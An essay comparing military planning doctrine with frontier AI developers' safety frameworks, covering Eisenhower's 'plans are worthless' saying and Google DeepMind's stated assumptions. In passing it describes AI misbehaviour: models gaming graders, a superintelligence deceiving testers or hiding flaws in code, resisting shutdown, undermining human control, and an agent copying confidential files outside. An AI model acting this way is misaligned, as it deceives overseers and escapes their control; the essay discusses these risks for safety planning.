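# Military planning doctrine as a model for AI developers' safety planning

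## Military doctrine and AI safety plans: what is being compared

Military planning doctrine is the official guidance that armed forces teach their officers on how to prepare for operations. Its writers assume that weather, accidents and the enemy will upset plans, and that commanders will have to act anyway. Companies that build advanced AI seem to face a similar planning problem. Several are trying to build systems more capable than people but cannot say with confidence when or how they will succeed, and critics complain that they have no credible plan for doing it safely. Military doctrine offers one standard for judging that complaint, though people can draw opposite conclusions from it.

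### Doctrine, plans and orders

Military doctrine is an armed force's official, taught guidance on how to plan and fight, which commanders apply with judgment. It is "authoritative but requires judgement in application", according to the glossary of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026). The United States gives its commanders slightly more discretion. Since 2019, US doctrine has constituted "official advice", with the commander's judgment "paramount in all situations", according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine site, the *Joint Electronic Library*. Saying that doctrine "requires" something of an AI company is therefore stronger than the language US military authorities use for their own commanders.

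In the United States, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs is required by law to develop doctrine for operations that involve more than one service. NATO's member nations approve the alliance's doctrine through a board of its Military Committee, and a standing office then publishes it. Much of doctrine comes from experience; the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Publications* page describes it as "distilled insights and wisdom" from past uses of military power. Doctrine also goes out of date; when NATO issued its current planning doctrine in June 2026, it told holders of the previous edition to destroy it.

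Doctrine explains how to plan any operation, while a plan covers a particular one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* describes planning as working out how (the ways) to use military capabilities (the means) to achieve objectives (the ends) at an acceptable level of risk. A staff analyzes the mission, develops several courses of action, tests them in war games and compares them. The commander then approves one, and the staff writes it up. NATO expects commanders and staffs to keep revising a plan as circumstances change.

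Staff officers prepare a plan in advance for an operation that may never happen, while subordinates must carry out an order. A plan can later become an order. For example, a headquarters might plan the evacuation of its country's citizens from a foreign capital where fighting may break out, listing ships, airfields and assembly points. If fighting starts and the government gives the signal, the commander puts the plan into effect, and it becomes what NATO calls an operation order. NATO calls a plan for a possible operation a contingency plan. By NATO's definition, staffs produce it "in as much detail as possible", even though they have to assume some of the facts.

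### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and analyze across many subjects. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the best known. Few companies can afford to train these models because the work takes what an analysis of an AI bill for the California Assembly calls "an extraordinarily high amount of compute power".

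Some of these companies expect to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. One worry is misuse, since a person with such a tool could do enormous harm. Another is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Misalignment can arise because developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well with human graders or automatic tests, rather than by writing its goals directly. The model may learn to earn good scores in ways the developers never wanted. Developers can retrain an ordinary model when they catch this fault, but they might never catch it in a superintelligence, because the system would understand more than the people checking it and, if it had the wrong goals, would have a reason to pass their tests.

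Some developers share this worry. *All the labs AI safety plans*, a 2025 survey from the website AISafety.info, points out that the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In the policies the survey covers, OpenAI listed resisting shutdown and behaving differently in safety tests than in real use among the abilities it was studying, and Google DeepMind included a section on the risk that AI systems "purposefully undermine human control".

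The policies in question are safety frameworks, which developers publish to link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. They set capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had a threshold for models that could significantly help a person with a basic scientific education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic's tests showed that a model had this ability, or if staff could not show that it fell safely short, the company needed a specified set of protections in place before release, including monitoring for misuse and security against theft of the model. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released with those protections, which it applied because it could not rule out that the model had this ability.

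Google DeepMind and OpenAI designed their 2025 frameworks in a similar way, and all three companies dealt more with misuse than with misalignment. Developers have since updated their frameworks. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) now requires large frontier developers to write a framework, implement it and post it on their websites, according to the bill digest from the news organization CalMatters.

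### Four documents that people call a plan

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "plan", which people use for at least four documents: a research agenda, a safety framework, an incident-response procedure, and an end-to-end account of how a company would reach superintelligence safely. The AISafety.info survey of safety frameworks has "safety plans" in its title, while David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), calls the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous". The title and the complaint are compatible because a company can have the first three documents and still lack the fourth.

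A research agenda is a list of questions that a company wants to answer and has committed people and money to. For example, an agenda might commit a company's researchers to a series of experiments on detecting deception by examining a model's internal computations. Suppose the experiments succeed and reveal that the company's newest model has been deceiving its testers. The agenda does not cover whether the company should then stop training, withdraw the model, or retrain it and risk teaching it to hide the deception better. It also does not cover what the company will do if the method never works.

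A safety framework attaches actions to findings, but it can leave some of those actions undefined. Anthropic's 2025 policy was like a military operation order that specified the signal for action but left many of the instructions blank. It set a threshold for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development, for instance through AI that improves itself, which is one way people expect superintelligence to arrive. A model at that level would have needed AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet defined. The company did commit to writing a case explaining why such a model posed no unacceptable risk of misalignment, but that commitment did not guarantee that anyone would be able to make the case.

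Even a complete safety framework would be a different kind of document from an operation plan. NATO distinguishes planning policy, which is prescriptive, from doctrine, which is descriptive, and a safety framework most resembles policy. It is a standing rule about what the company must do whenever a model reaches a certain level. A company could obey that rule and still have no detailed plan for reaching its objective.

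An incident-response procedure sets out who takes charge in the hours and days after something has gone wrong, how staff contain the damage, and whom they notify. A developer can have such a procedure without a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited the Chinese developer Z.ai with some meaningful incident-response infrastructure, although it had published no safety framework. California's SB-53 also makes publishing a framework and reporting critical safety incidents separate duties, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), though reporting is only one part of incident response.

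Suppose an AI agent working inside a company copies confidential files to an outside server. Staff follow the response procedure perfectly, and within a week they have revoked the agent's access, recovered the files, told the authorities and repaired the fault. The company then goes back to training a more capable agent by the same methods, knowing little more than before about whether it will be able to control the new agent.

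An end-to-end account would connect the company's present models to its objective. In the Joint Chiefs' terms, the company would state the end (a superintelligence that people can safely rely on), the means (research, computing power, staff, time), the ways it expects those means to produce that end, and the risk it considers acceptable. For each stage, it would also say what evidence would persuade it to continue, what it would do without that evidence, and who would decide. The account need not be long or precise about dates, and much of it could refer to the research agenda and the safety framework. It would be useful because readers could see each point between today's models and the objective where success depends on a discovery nobody has yet made.

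### Two readings of the doctrine

The dispute is mostly about the end-to-end account, in which a company writes out its whole path to superintelligence. AI researchers have argued in public about whether a company can or should do this, and either side can draw on military doctrine. Uncertainty about the future would be an odd reason not to write narrower plans, such as whom to call if a model's files go missing.

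On a permissive reading, military doctrine excuses AI developers from writing detailed plans. On this view, soldiers know that plans fail, and Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, said that plans are worthless but planning is everything. If soldiers with long experience of war put so little trust in detailed plans, an AI company working on a technology without precedent has even less reason to write one. It should hire able people, keep its options open and respond to what it finds. Supporters of this reading can also quote NATO's planning principles: "no planning process can accurately predict the results of activity".

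On a demanding reading, a developer that took doctrine seriously would have contingency branches ready, and most developers do not. A branch is an option prepared in advance for changing the current operation if a stated contingency arises. A proponent of this reading can cite the same passage, in which NATO concludes from the limits of prediction that plans must allow for flexibility and adaptation throughout an operation. NATO also includes branches among the standard concepts of operations design. On this reading, uncertainty is the reason to prepare alternatives. A developer would decide beforehand what to do if, say, its tests for deception stopped working, and would do any preparatory work the alternative needed.

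These readings are partly compatible. The permissive reading concerns how much detail belongs in a company's main plan, while the demanding reading concerns whether the company has prepared to depart from it. A company might sensibly keep its main plan brief and work out its branches in detail. The demanding reading also includes the factual claim that developers mostly lack branches. Their published documents can support or undermine that claim without reference to military history, though a company may have plans it has not published.

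The rest of both readings is an argument by analogy. Armed forces plan for uncertainty in a certain way, frontier developers face a similar kind of uncertainty, and so developers should plan that way too. This argument requires an accurate account of doctrine, which means checking what armed forces write and teach as well as what a famous general once said. The two situations must also be alike in the respects that make the military method effective, and high stakes on both sides are not enough. For example, doctrine draws on experience of many past operations, but nobody has experience of superintelligence. A planning method that depends on such experience may not carry over, although one that assumes only that planners don't know what will happen next may carry over well. If the analogy failed altogether, both readings would lose their support, and the case for or against detailed safety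 plans would have to rest on reasons drawn from AI itself.

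## Fog, friction and the saying that plans are worthless

Eisenhower was repeating an old army saying when he called plans worthless. Long before he joined the army, soldiers had a theory of why plans fail. Much of it comes from Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon and left his book *On War* unfinished when he died in 1831.

### Friction and fog

Clausewitz wrote in *On War*, "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He called the cause friction and explained it with a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey by evening, which is easy with good horses and a good road. At the next-to-last station, however, he finds no horses, or bad ones. Then the country turns hilly, the road gets worse and night falls, and he is glad to reach any lodging at all. None of these mishaps was serious, and nobody would have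 bothered to include them in a plan.

An army has more friction than a traveller because it consists of individuals, "each of which keeps up its own friction in all directions". Even the least important man in a battalion can delay it, though on paper the battalion is a single piece that a reliable officer moves on command. Danger and exhaustion make delays more likely. The weather also causes accidents that nobody could have calculated. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one, or leave cavalry stuck in heavy ground when it should charge.

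Fog is now the usual name for uncertain information in war. *The Fog Of War* (2026), a reader's letter in The News-Gazette, points out that Clausewitz did not use the phrase "fog of war". He did write that commanders have to plan in "a mere twilight", which, like fog or moonlight, makes things look larger and stranger than they are. He thought that most reports in war were false and that frightened people exaggerated them. In his view, an inexperienced officer is worst off when several false reports agree. Contradictory reports would make him stop and check, but each report that matches the others adds to the false picture, until he makes a hurried decision that soon turns out to be foolish.

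Clausewitz told commanders to hold to their convictions against alarming news and, if in doubt, to lean toward hope. This advice may suit a general whose men overstate danger, but an AI company should be wary of it because its staff have commercial reasons to understate danger.

Fog is a commander's lack of accurate information, and friction is whatever hinders the execution of his orders. Suppose a general wrongly believes that the enemy holds an empty village, and his guns spend the morning shelling it. The gunners followed his orders exactly, but his information was wrong. Now suppose he knows the village is empty and orders a battalion to occupy it by noon, but mud delays the battalion until five. Better scouting would have prevented the wasted shelling, but only a drier road or an earlier start would have brought the battalion there on time.

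Clausewitz distinguished fog from friction less sharply. He gave literal fog as an example of friction, because it can hide the enemy or keep a report from reaching the general. He also called the difficulty of seeing things correctly one of the greatest sources of friction. In *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, a chapter hosted on the website Clausewitz Studies, he grouped danger, exertion, information and friction together as "a general friction", a broad sense of the term that includes fog.

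The narrower usage is more helpful for thinking about AI developers, because they can have one problem without the other. If a company's tests don't reveal that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, its managers are in fog. If the tests reveal the danger and the managers order the right safeguard, but an engineer installs it on only some of the company's servers, the problem is friction, and better tests will not solve it.

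Clausewitz saw the enemy as a further obstacle, because its reactions oppose "anything like a regular plan". Many commentators have emphasized such passages more than what he wrote about planning. Holmes argues in *Planning versus chaos in Clausewitz's On War* that they have missed a dominant theme of *On War*. He says Clausewitz wanted plans to predict the enemy's responses and allow for them. *On War* offers good support for this reading, including Clausewitz's remark that nobody in his senses should start a war without being clear how he intends to conduct it.

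The passages in Clausewitz that seem to favor improvisation mostly concern general knowledge about war, which he called theory, rather than plans for particular campaigns. He thought that no system of rules could determine what a commander should do, and that theory should "educate the mind of the future leader" but not guide him on the battlefield. He also thought a general had to know about friction in order to overcome it where possible and to avoid expecting more precision than it allows. But he had a low opinion of generals who were overawed by it.

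### Moltke's sentence and his timetables

"No plan survives contact with the enemy" paraphrases Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian General Staff, the army's planning body, from 1857 to 1888. He wrote in his 1871 essay "On Strategy" that no plan extends "with any certainty" past the army's first encounter with the enemy's main force (as translated on the quotation site WIST).

Just before that sentence, Moltke explained that victory or defeat in a battle changes the situation so much that nobody can predict what will follow, so the commander has to base his next decisions on the result. He thought this was what Napoleon meant by saying that he had never had a plan of operations. A commander could keep his objective in mind throughout a campaign, but he could not fix the path to it beforehand.

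Moltke was writing about how far ahead anyone can plan. The popular version changes this to say that every plan fails, partly by dropping the words "with any certainty". In the original, a plan might work perfectly up to the first big battle, and some of it might hold afterward, though nobody could count on that.

Up to that battle, Moltke planned in detail. In his history of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, he described how his staff had worked out each unit's starting point, day and hour of departure, length of journey, meal stops and destination. When war came, he wrote, nothing needed changing, and the king only had to sign the order to start the movement. Within about three weeks, Prussia and its German allies had several hundred thousand men near the French frontier.

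The staff left open most of what those men would do next, beyond a general resolve to find the main French force and attack it with superior numbers. Events soon justified this when, on August 6, 1870, subordinate commanders began battles at Spicheren and Wörth that Moltke had not ordered for that day. He tolerated much of this initiative, and his approach helped form what armies now call mission command.

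Moltke was praising his own staff, and supply trains did pile up behind the armies once the fighting started. Still, the way he divided the problem makes sense. The troop trains ran through German territory, on timetables his staff controlled, before the French could interfere. He tried to settle less in advance when an outcome depended more on the enemy.

Anyone who quotes Moltke against detailed plans has to explain those timetables. An AI company also has some matters largely under its own control. Whatever its next model is like, the company can decide in advance who may halt a training run and how staff would disconnect the model from outside networks.

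### Eisenhower's speech of November 1957

Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944, was U.S. president when he made his remark famous. The American Presidency Project lists the occasion as the National Defense Executive Reserve Conference on November 14, 1957. The government trained the reserve's members, many of them from business, in peacetime to take executive posts in an emergency. Eisenhower had set up the reserve through *Executive Order 10660* (1956), which also required an official to report to him every year on its progress.

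Eisenhower began with a story about the army's staff college at Leavenworth, quoted at length in *Quote of the day from Ike* (Chemjobber, 2015). Before the First World War, students there worked on maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne, in France and along its border with Germany. Some reformers found this silly and wanted maps of places where the American army might fight. The college switched to areas that included Leavenworth and Gettysburg, Pennsylvania. About two years later, he said, the army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne.

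Eisenhower seems to have meant that officers who had practiced on the wrong ground could still use what they had learned about moving and supplying an army when they had to fight in France. The story is a slightly odd illustration of this, because the old maps had been exactly right, and a listener could conclude that the college should have kept them and that a good forecast is worth a lot. Clausewitz had made a point similar to Eisenhower's when he compared the good theorist to a swimming instructor who teaches the strokes on dry land, where they look ridiculous to anyone who forgets that they are meant for water.

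Eisenhower argued that an emergency is unexpected by definition, so it will not happen the way anyone planned. The first thing to do, he said, is to take all the plans off the top shelf, throw them out the window and start again. But people who have not been planning "can't start to work, intelligently at least". He told his audience to plan so that they would stay "steeped in the character of the problem" they might one day have to solve.

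Eisenhower's argument is weakest where it moves from calling emergencies "unexpected" to saying that plans should be thrown "out the window". An emergency can come at an unexpected time and still follow a familiar pattern. A fire brigade does not know which house will burn next Tuesday, but its plan for getting there usually works. Eisenhower's advice fits best when an emergency is both sudden and of a new kind.

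The history of the saying also suggests a narrower meaning than the famous wording does. Quote Investigator's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020) traces it to a 1950 letter from Eisenhower to an American diplomat, which credited a successful soldier with the remark that "Peace-time plans are of no particular value, but peace-time planning is indispensable." A staff writes peacetime plans before it knows when, where or perhaps even whom it will fight, so the remark does not apply to an order for an attack the next morning.

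By 1957 Eisenhower had dropped the word "peace-time", although his reference to emergencies limited the saying in much the same way. In *Six Crises* (1962), Richard Nixon, his vice president, quoted him as saying that in preparing for battle he had always found that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". This version, which appears in the notes to the quotation on WIST (2010), extends the saying from emergencies to battles, where Eisenhower's own record gives it less support.

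Some planners think even the 1957 version undervalues plans. A former military and city planner who reposted Quote Investigator's article called the phrase "catchy, but inaccurate". He wrote that officers keep contingency plans, test and refine them in exercises with allies, and return to them as a crisis approaches. He thought the United States had planned its two wars against Iraq thoroughly and fought them well, but that bad planning, bad execution or both ruined the occupation that followed. This is one practitioner's opinion, but the practice he describes is hard to reconcile with the idea that the finished document has no value.

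### Three readings, tested against Normandy

People who quote the saying might mean that planning is pointless, that nobody should expect to carry out a plan unchanged, or that the value of planning lies in what the planners learn.

Eisenhower almost certainly did not think planning was pointless. The second half of his sentence praises planning, and he was speaking to people whom his own government was training for emergencies years ahead. In a 1956 speech quoted by the Eisenhower Library, he had also criticized a predecessor for making decisions like a football quarterback who cannot call the next play until he sees how the last one turned out. He called that "no way to run a government". A better authority for improvising is the British war correspondent who wrote in 1877 that plans are worthless once the fighting begins and that "all depends on the inspiration of the moment". Quote Investigator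 lists him as a precursor of the saying, but he said nothing there in favor of planning.

The warning against expecting to carry out a plan unchanged fits the speech much better. If anything, Eisenhower went further, because he spoke of starting again where most people would speak of adjusting the plan. He acted less drastically than that in June 1944.

The Normandy landings required a low tide soon after dawn, so that crews could see the German obstacles on the beaches, and moonlight for the airborne troops. Only a few days in early June offered both. Eisenhower had chosen June 5, but on June 4 he postponed the invasion by a day because of a bad forecast, and ships that had already sailed had to turn back. That evening his chief meteorologist predicted a short spell of better weather. Air Marshal Leigh-Mallory doubted that they should rely on it, while General Montgomery and Eisenhower's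 chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, thought the risk worth taking, according to *Remembering Dwight David Eisenhower on D-Day*. Eisenhower set the invasion for June 6.

The forecast was fog in the figurative sense, and the returning ships were friction. Eisenhower dealt with both by delaying the operation, which involved 11,590 aircraft, by one day and keeping nearly everything else the same. Subordinates made further changes on the spot. At Utah Beach, currents carried the first troops more than a mile from their planned landing site, and their officers decided to attack from there. But nobody discarded the plan. The Allies had chosen the time and place themselves, so the landings were not an emergency as Eisenhower later defined one, and a detailed plan was worth having.

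The idea that planners benefit from what they learn is closest to Eisenhower's words about staying steeped in the problem. It also helps explain how he could settle the weather question so quickly. His staff had already worked out which days would work, how long the fleet could wait, and that the next suitable tides would come about two weeks later. Without that knowledge, he would have had a forecast but no good way to judge the consequences of a delay.

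Besides teaching the staff about the problem, planning let the Allies coordinate their forces and prepare equipment in advance. Thousands of pilots and ships' captains had taken no part in the planning and needed written orders to know where to be and when. The Allies had also built artificial harbors that they could tow across the Channel, because planning had shown the need for them. The staff could not have produced those harbors in the first week of June, however well they understood the supply problem. Eisenhower's speech gives a good reason to plan, but it leaves out these other two benefits, which he plainly relied on as commander.

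Shortly before the landings, Eisenhower also drafted a statement to use if they failed. In it he announced that he had withdrawn the troops, explained that he had acted on the best information available, and wrote, "If any blame or fault attaches to the attempt it is mine alone." He put it in his wallet and never needed it. The note shows that he had treated failure as a real possibility and had decided who would answer for it. But it was hardly a contingency plan, because it contained no instructions for getting anyone off the beaches. The head of an AI company could quickly write a similar statement, but the staff would still need instructions for responding to a failure.

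### What someone who quotes the saying has to show

Eisenhower's words can justify dropping a plan that no longer fits the situation, or a company's refusal to describe in detail events that nobody can foresee. They don't excuse a company that has not planned, because his advice assumes that it already has plans to throw out.

Anyone who quotes Eisenhower should therefore be able to name the situations they worked through, what they learned and what they changed as a result. If the main benefit of planning is what planners learn, the people who would have to act in the emergency need to do the planning themselves, as the members of Eisenhower's reserve were meant to do. A company that pays consultants to write its plan will gain little of that understanding.

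Suppose an AI company's chief executive quotes Eisenhower to argue that the path to superintelligence is too uncertain to plan. The company could justify the quotation by showing that its research, security and legal staff had spent several days working through a case in which their best test for deception stops working a month before a release. They might have discovered that nobody knew who could delay the release, and the company might then have given one person that authority. The exercise would have been worthwhile even if the written plan it produced was out of date within a year. If the company has done no such planning, then by Eisenhower's standard it could not start to work intelligently in an emergency. Some AI researchers reject the very idea of "having a plan" for superintelligence. They may have good reasons, but Eisenhower's speech doesn't support their view.

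The company would not have to publish any of this. Armed forces classify their contingency plans, and a developer might have good reason to keep secret how it would respond to a theft or to a model that evaded its controls. It could still show the records to a government or an outside assessor, who could check that it had done the planning.

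## How detailed a plan should be, and what it may assume

US officers plan at four levels of detail, and a plan at the lowest level may be only a briefing or a memo. The levels come from *Joint Planning* (Joint Publication 5-0), which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* calls the "keystone document" on planning.

The 2017 edition of *Joint Publication 5-0, Joint Planning* was the fifth since 1995 (Townsend, 2017), and another followed in December 2020. The four levels come from the 2020 edition. A newer edition may be in force, but only people with a military access card can see the full list of current publications.

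### Four levels of detail

| Level | What it contains | What it leaves out | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commander's estimate | Several courses of action, compared, with one recommended | Most of the arrangements for carrying them out | Leaders want to see their options |
| 2. Base plan | How the operation would run, the main forces, their support and a rough timeline | Normally, all annexes | Leaders want one approach sketched from start to finish |
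| 3. Concept plan | A shortened operation plan, with annexes on matters such as intelligence, logistics and command | Usually, the schedule for moving forces | Leaders want supporting arrangements worked out, but accept that the plan will need expanding before use |
| 4. Operation plan | A full description of the operation, every relevant annex, and a schedule for moving forces and supplies | Whatever only the crisis itself can settle | The contingency is critical to national security, or its size or timing calls for detailed preparation |

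The conditions in the last column for writing an operation plan come from doctrine, which also lists cases where allies may need the detail for their own planning or where only detailed work may reveal a shortage of troops or equipment. Doctrine is less specific about when to stop at a lower level of detail, so the other entries in that column are inferences from what each kind of plan contains. Planners also use "base plan" to mean the main course of action, from which branches depart, whatever its level of detail.

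For example, a staff planning to evacuate citizens from a foreign capital might use a commander's estimate to compare flying people out, taking them out by sea, and telling them to shelter until a ceasefire, and then recommend flying. A base plan would describe the airlift, including roughly how many aircraft and soldiers it needs and how many days it should take. A concept plan would add annexes covering matters such as where the fuel comes from and who commands the soldiers guarding the airport. An operation plan would also list which unit leaves which base on which day.

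According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defense secretary gives military planners written guidance on contingency plans, with the President's approval. Planners' superiors also decide how detailed the plan for a particular contingency should be. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, must have the safety framework that California requires, but beyond that it can decide for itself how fully to plan its path to superintelligence, or whether to plan it at all.

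US officers write a full operation plan when the stakes are high, when time will be short, or when they need to discover what they lack. How predictable the contingency is isn't one of the conditions. This is a problem for the permissive reading of doctrine, because a company that expects to build superintelligence can't plausibly call the stakes low. However, planners can write a movement schedule only for units and ships that already exist, not for a weapon that nobody has invented.

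A developer could therefore plan different parts of its work at different levels of detail. It could plan in full what it already controls, such as who may halt a training run, while its method for controlling a superintelligence might have to stay at the level of a commander's estimate. But even an estimate compares several options and makes a recommendation, so supporters of the permissive reading can cite it as a precedent for a short plan, though not for a plan with only one option.

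### The tests of a valid plan

US reviewers check whether a plan is adequate, feasible, acceptable, complete and compliant with joint doctrine. When a staff offers several courses of action, each should also be distinguishable from the others.

An adequate plan would accomplish the mission, so one that brought out the embassy's employees and left everyone else behind would be inadequate, even if it ran smoothly. A feasible plan can succeed with the time and resources available, so one that needs twelve transport aircraft is infeasible if the command can get only four. An acceptable plan is lawful, politically supportable and worth the resources and risk it involves. The staff might be able to clear a road to the airport by shelling a crowded district, but no government should accept that. A complete plan covers every task the mission involves, so one that flew people to a neighboring country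 without assigning anyone to receive them would be incomplete. Plans are distinguishable if they differ enough to give the commander a real choice. Two airlifts that use the same airport and aircraft but start a day apart are not distinguishable.

A plan's length doesn't determine whether it passes these tests. A two-hundred-page plan for an airlift is useless if the aircraft aren't available, while a brief plan can be complete if it covers each task in a sentence.

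For an AI company, feasibility is probably the hardest test. Suppose it plans to control a superintelligence by reading the system's internal computations for signs of deception, although nobody has built a tool that does this reliably. More detail on staffing and budgets won't make that plan feasible. The company might reasonably assume that such a tool will exist in time, but it would then have to treat that assumption as carefully as military planners are supposed to treat theirs.

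### What planners may assume

A planning assumption is something planners treat as true so they can continue planning, and must later confirm or drop. In the method the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe, planners identify their assumptions after defining the problem and before developing options, so a bad assumption can undermine every option.

Under US doctrine, an assumption must be logical, realistic and essential for planning to continue. The staff planning the evacuation may not know whether the airport will stay open. If the government's best troops hold it and the rebels are far away, it is logical and realistic to assume that it will. The assumption is also essential, since nobody can plan an airlift without an airport. It would be unrealistic to assume that the rebels have no anti-aircraft missiles merely because missiles would ruin the plan. Doctrine specifically warns planners against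 assuming away an enemy's capabilities or crediting their own side with capabilities it is unlikely to have. Assuming clear skies would be unnecessary if the aircraft could land in rain. Planners should make as few assumptions as they can, because each one could turn out to be wrong.

The staff must then work out what information would show whether each assumption is true, and request it from whoever can supply it. If the commander needs the answer for an important decision, it goes on a list of critical information that the staff must report. The staff should replace assumptions with facts as soon as possible and try to settle all of them before the commander issues the order, though doctrine sets no calendar deadline.

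Some assumptions remain uncertain until a crisis begins. A foreign government may promise to admit the aircraft and then change its mind when the fighting starts. Planners can test other assumptions in peacetime, for instance by landing a few transport aircraft at the airport during an exercise.

If an assumption proves false, the planners have to change the plan, and they should already have considered how. Doctrine advises them to war-game a plan both with each assumption true and with it false. Planning is "recursive", as the Joint Chiefs of Staff put it, so a problem that emerges late may require them to redo several earlier steps. They will recover much faster if they have prepared a branch, such as an evacuation by sea.

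### Being explicit without being detailed

A common objection to detailed safety plans is that dates and figures can make a guess look like knowledge. A US military staff can write down the day a unit should arrive because it knows where the unit is and how fast the ship travels, much as Moltke's staff knew the Prussian railways. The objection is fair because nobody has comparable figures for superintelligence. But a company can state its assumptions and choices explicitly without giving dates or quantities.

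Suppose a developer plans to have its current AI model check code written by a more capable successor. It might write, "By June 2029 our monitoring models will catch 98.7 percent of the flaws that a superintelligence hides in code." The figure is falsely precise, because nobody could have measured it without a superintelligence to test. The developer has also left out what it will do if the figure is wrong.

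The company could avoid that mistake by writing, "We will ensure that our oversight keeps pace with increasingly capable models." This promise contains no figure to get wrong, but it is so vague that nobody could show the company had broken it.

A better sentence would be: "We assume that our current model can find flaws that its successor hides in code; the head of security will test this before the successor works on our own systems, and if the test fails, the successor will stay off them." This still has no date or percentage, but a reader can see what the company is relying on, who will check it, and what happens if it proves false. The test is due before a specific event, just as a military staff tries to settle its assumptions before the order goes out.

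The head of security would need more detail before she could run the test. She would have to decide what counts as failing, and she should do so before she sees the results, when nobody is yet impatient to start using the successor. She may well want a number, which is reasonable because a pass mark is a decision, and a company can make its decisions as exact as it likes. Equally exact predictions would risk false precision. When a developer explains that it can't yet give specifics, as Anthropic has, it matters whether the missing specifics are predictions or decisions.

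### Google DeepMind's stated assumptions

Google DeepMind has been more explicit than detailed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) describes how the company means to prevent AI from causing severe harm to humanity. It focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems that are at least as good as the top one percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It says developers have to prepare protections before they have clear evidence of dangerous abilities, which is a good reason to state assumptions openly.

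Their extended abstract lists four background assumptions:

- **No human ceiling.** The authors see no fundamental obstacle that would keep AI at human level under the current approach to building it. They conclude that people alone will not be able to supervise sufficiently powerful systems, and that AI will have to help.
- **Timelines.** They are highly uncertain when powerful AI will arrive but find it plausible that it will be by 2030. They therefore favor protections that they can quickly add to present training methods.
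- **Acceleration.** They think AI may automate research, which would produce better AI, which would speed up research further. People might then have very little time to notice and fix problems, so AI may need to do more of the safety work.
- **Continuity.** They expect no large, sudden jumps in general ability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. They conclude that they can test their approach as they go, and that it need not work for arbitrarily capable systems.

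This plan ties each assumption to a choice, which makes it a good example of explicit planning. For instance, it sets aside safety methods with stronger theoretical guarantees because they seemed unlikely to be ready in time. If it became clear that powerful AI was decades away, a reader would know to reconsider those methods.

The extended abstract is weaker on how anyone would find out that an assumption was false. None of its four assumptions has a test of its own, a person responsible for checking it, or an expiry date. The year 2030 is not an expiry date, because the authors called arrival by then plausible, and a plausible event may not happen. They expect their approach to evolve with new ideas and evidence, but they don't name any finding that would oblige them to revise it.

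The assumption of continuity, that capabilities improve without large jumps, comes closest to having a test. According to the paper, the company can run experiments as capabilities improve, and so detect flawed assumptions that appear only at higher capability levels. But this method depends on continuity itself. If a model's abilities jumped far beyond its predecessor's, earlier experiments might give no warning, and the company would lose its safeguard against false assumptions just when one had failed.

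Continuity is also the most dangerous assumption to get wrong. If AI never gets far beyond human level, or arrives much later than 2030, the company will have prepared too early and perhaps passed over some better methods. If AI suddenly leaps ahead, the results could be far worse. The authors acknowledge that a single jump from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete would very likely bring a major problem they had not foreseen, but they argue that AI progress doesn't appear to be that discontinuous. Still, a military planner would want someone watching this assumption closely and a branch ready in case it failed.

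The paper's approach to misuse is a good model for such a check. Shah and colleagues propose that the company write a detailed argument for why its safeguards are sufficient, identify the argument's assumptions, and have a red team, a group that plays the attacker, look for flaws in them. The red team might be told exactly how the safeguards work, to make up for the extra effort a real attacker could put in. It should also be separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. Google DeepMind could check continuity in a similar way by having a separate team forecast each new model's abilities before training and compare the forecast with the results. One bad forecast might only mean that the forecasters were bad, but repeated large underestimates would be a warning.

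### What the paper leaves for later

The paper leaves goal drift and the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. It excludes mistakes, in which an AI system does damage without knowing that it will, on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering can handle most of them. It also excludes structural risk, meaning harm that arises from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems, and that no single developer could prevent by fixing its own model. Reducing such risk often takes new norms or institutions.

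These limits are sensible for a technical paper, but they mean the paper is not an end-to-end account of how to reach superintelligence safely. Judged as one, it would be incomplete by the military tests, though it may be adequate for its narrower purpose.

The postponed work could become urgent quickly. The authors plan for abilities that could plausibly arise "during the next several scales", meaning the next few large increases in the resources that go into AI, and defer work on more powerful ones. They do not define "several". They also stress that continuity does not limit how fast AI improves from month to month. If research accelerates as they think it may, several scales could pass much faster than they do now, and a company on an ordinary schedule would not have started studying superintelligence's novel risks by the time that work was needed.

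By December 2026 the paper was twenty months old, and events had tested some of its assumptions more than others. Only a long stall in AI progress would be strong evidence against the assumptions about human-level limits and timelines, and progress had not stalled. A developer can check for acceleration in its own records by measuring whether comparable research projects take less time as AI does more of the work.

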